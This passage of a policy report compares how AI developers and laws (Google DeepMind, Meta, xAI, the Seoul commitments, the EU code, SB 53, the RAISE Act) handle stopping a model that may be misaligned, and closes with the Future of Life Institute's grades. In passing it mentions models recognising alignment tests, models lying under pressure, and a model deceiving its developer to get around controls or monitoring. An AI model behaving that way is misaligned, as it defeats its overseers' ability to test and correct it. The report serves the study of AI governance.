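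At the lowest threshold, Google can accept a model without further safeguards if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That judgement would depend heavily on alignment tests, which capable models increasingly recognise as tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI, welcomes the earlier threshold but calls its definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

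#### Who can stop a model at Google

Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. The GovAI reviewer objects that the policy doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of executives. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Critics fear the team will lose access and independence. Because the policy doesn't name a decision-maker, outsiders can't tell whether the move changes who can stop a model.

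If a model reaches one of the upper thresholds and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google will "aim to share" relevant information with governments and may consider telling other organisations. A failed safety case for a model that Google keeps inside the company might never become public.

| Question | AGI safety paper (2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
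| What counts as failure? | A model that is misaligned despite its training; a false assumption | Unacceptable risk from a model that has reached a threshold |
| What signal shows it? | Monitoring, stress tests, and tests of the approach as models improve | Capability tests, Google's own rate of progress, safety cases |
| What level is decisive? | No number | Described in words for capabilities; none for acceptable risk |
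| What action follows? | Contain the model; rethink the plan if the basic approach to AI changes | No release or high-risk internal use |
| Who decides? | Not stated | An unnamed governance function |
| Who is told? | Not stated | Governments, in some cases |

On 30 September, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its stated reason was to avoid misuse by hackers, so this is evidence that Google will delay a product over a dangerous capability, but only weak evidence of what it would do with a model it couldn't show to be aligned.

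### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both have frameworks for dangerous capabilities, but neither appears to have published a plan for aligning systems much more capable than people.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" risk level and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute counts it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among the companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development unilaterally. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

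In August 2025 xAI took the rarer step of publishing a numerical limit for an alignment test. The test, called MASK, measures how often a model lies under pressure, and xAI said it would release a system only if it lied in fewer than half of cases. This condition is easy to check, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. The company also said it might temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure that ties a crossed threshold to a decision about release, no test data on AI research ability, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Without tests of research ability, xAI could easily miss when its models become able to automate the development of their successors.

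### The Seoul commitments

All of these companies had already made the same promise about stopping. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

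On paper, this clause goes further than most of the companies' own policies, because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for competition. The risks it refers to include losing control of a misaligned model, so a developer that couldn't make a safety case for Agent N+1 could fall under it. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the clause doesn't restrict a company over misalignment if that company has set no threshold for it.

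Signatories have a mixed record on publishing a framework, which was the easier part. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original 16, ten of which are among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). METR's list is older than Google's version 3.1, but the Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks in July 2026.

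The promise to stop has weakened at the leading companies. Anthropic now commits to explaining a decision to proceed without the safeguards it thinks necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop or deploy at all. Google applies its misalignment safeguards to deployment but not to further training. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, accuses companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies are less extreme than he suggests, since OpenAI, for example, still promises to halt development at its highest threshold. It's difficult to show that any company has broken the Seoul clause, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its mitigations are good enough.

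### What the law requires

Lawmakers have made some of these duties firmer, mostly those to publish and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter contains the strongest stopping rule of the three in the table below. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests. Otherwise they must first reduce the risk, and withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. One of the risks they must assess is loss of control, including through misalignment. A developer whose alignment research has visibly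 failed should find it hard to call that risk acceptable. But the developer makes the determination itself, and it must define its risk levels in terms of capabilities, while measures of the model's tendencies are optional.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. It doesn't require anyone to stop. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One type of incident is close to catching a model scheming. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.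 A failed safety case, or a research programme that finds no solution, does not count as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows much the same model, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators removed the ban when they amended the law.

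| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Don't proceed while systemic risk is unacceptable | No duty beyond the developer's own framework | No duty beyond the developer's own framework |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Developers describe how they use outside assessors |
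| Failed alignment plan | Covered if the developer finds the risk of losing control unacceptable | Only if a model is caught deceiving its developer, or does serious harm | Much as in California |

Outside checks also cover less than an audit of an alignment plan would. An evaluator can test a model for dangerous capabilities without seeing how the developer combined thousands of research results into a safety assessment. In September, Google, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. It might eventually go further than current checks, since the Associated Press reported that it provides for an external auditor and a board committee.

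SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a stopping condition written into that framework becomes a legal duty, with a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of a large training run, but a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

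The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. The GovAI reviewer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under SB 53 and the EU code, while Google appears to use one framework for everything. A company with two documents could put its strongest commitments in the one that regulators don't enforce, so anyone judging a stopping condition should check which document contains it.

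### The gradings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the latest independent attempt to grade the companies' plans. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. They graded each area against an absolute standard and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The existential safety area, which has four indicators, comes closest to assessing whether a company has a credible plan for keeping highly capable AI under control.

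| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, seven of the nine companies score lower on existential safety than on safety frameworks, and the other two fail both. Developers have become fairly good at writing policies about capability thresholds, but the reviewers think their plans for controlling systems that cross those thresholds are much weaker. The reviewers credited work such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments but called the efforts "entirely inadequate", and doubted approaches based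 on interpretability or on reading a model's reasoning because "detection is not prevention". That criticism is fair if a plan's only response to a bad result is to retrain and test again, but less fair if the plan stops work when a monitor finds something, since detection then does prevent harm.

The small differences between grades don't mean much. The institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed that OpenAI deserved a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The institute also chose the reviewers, and in 2023 it campaigned for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

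Low grades can also partly reflect not answering the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, and those four are among the five lowest-scoring companies. The grades predate the Hugging Face attack, the pauses that followed and METR's access to Anthropic, so the next edition's grades will be the first based partly on how the companies behaved when something went wrong.
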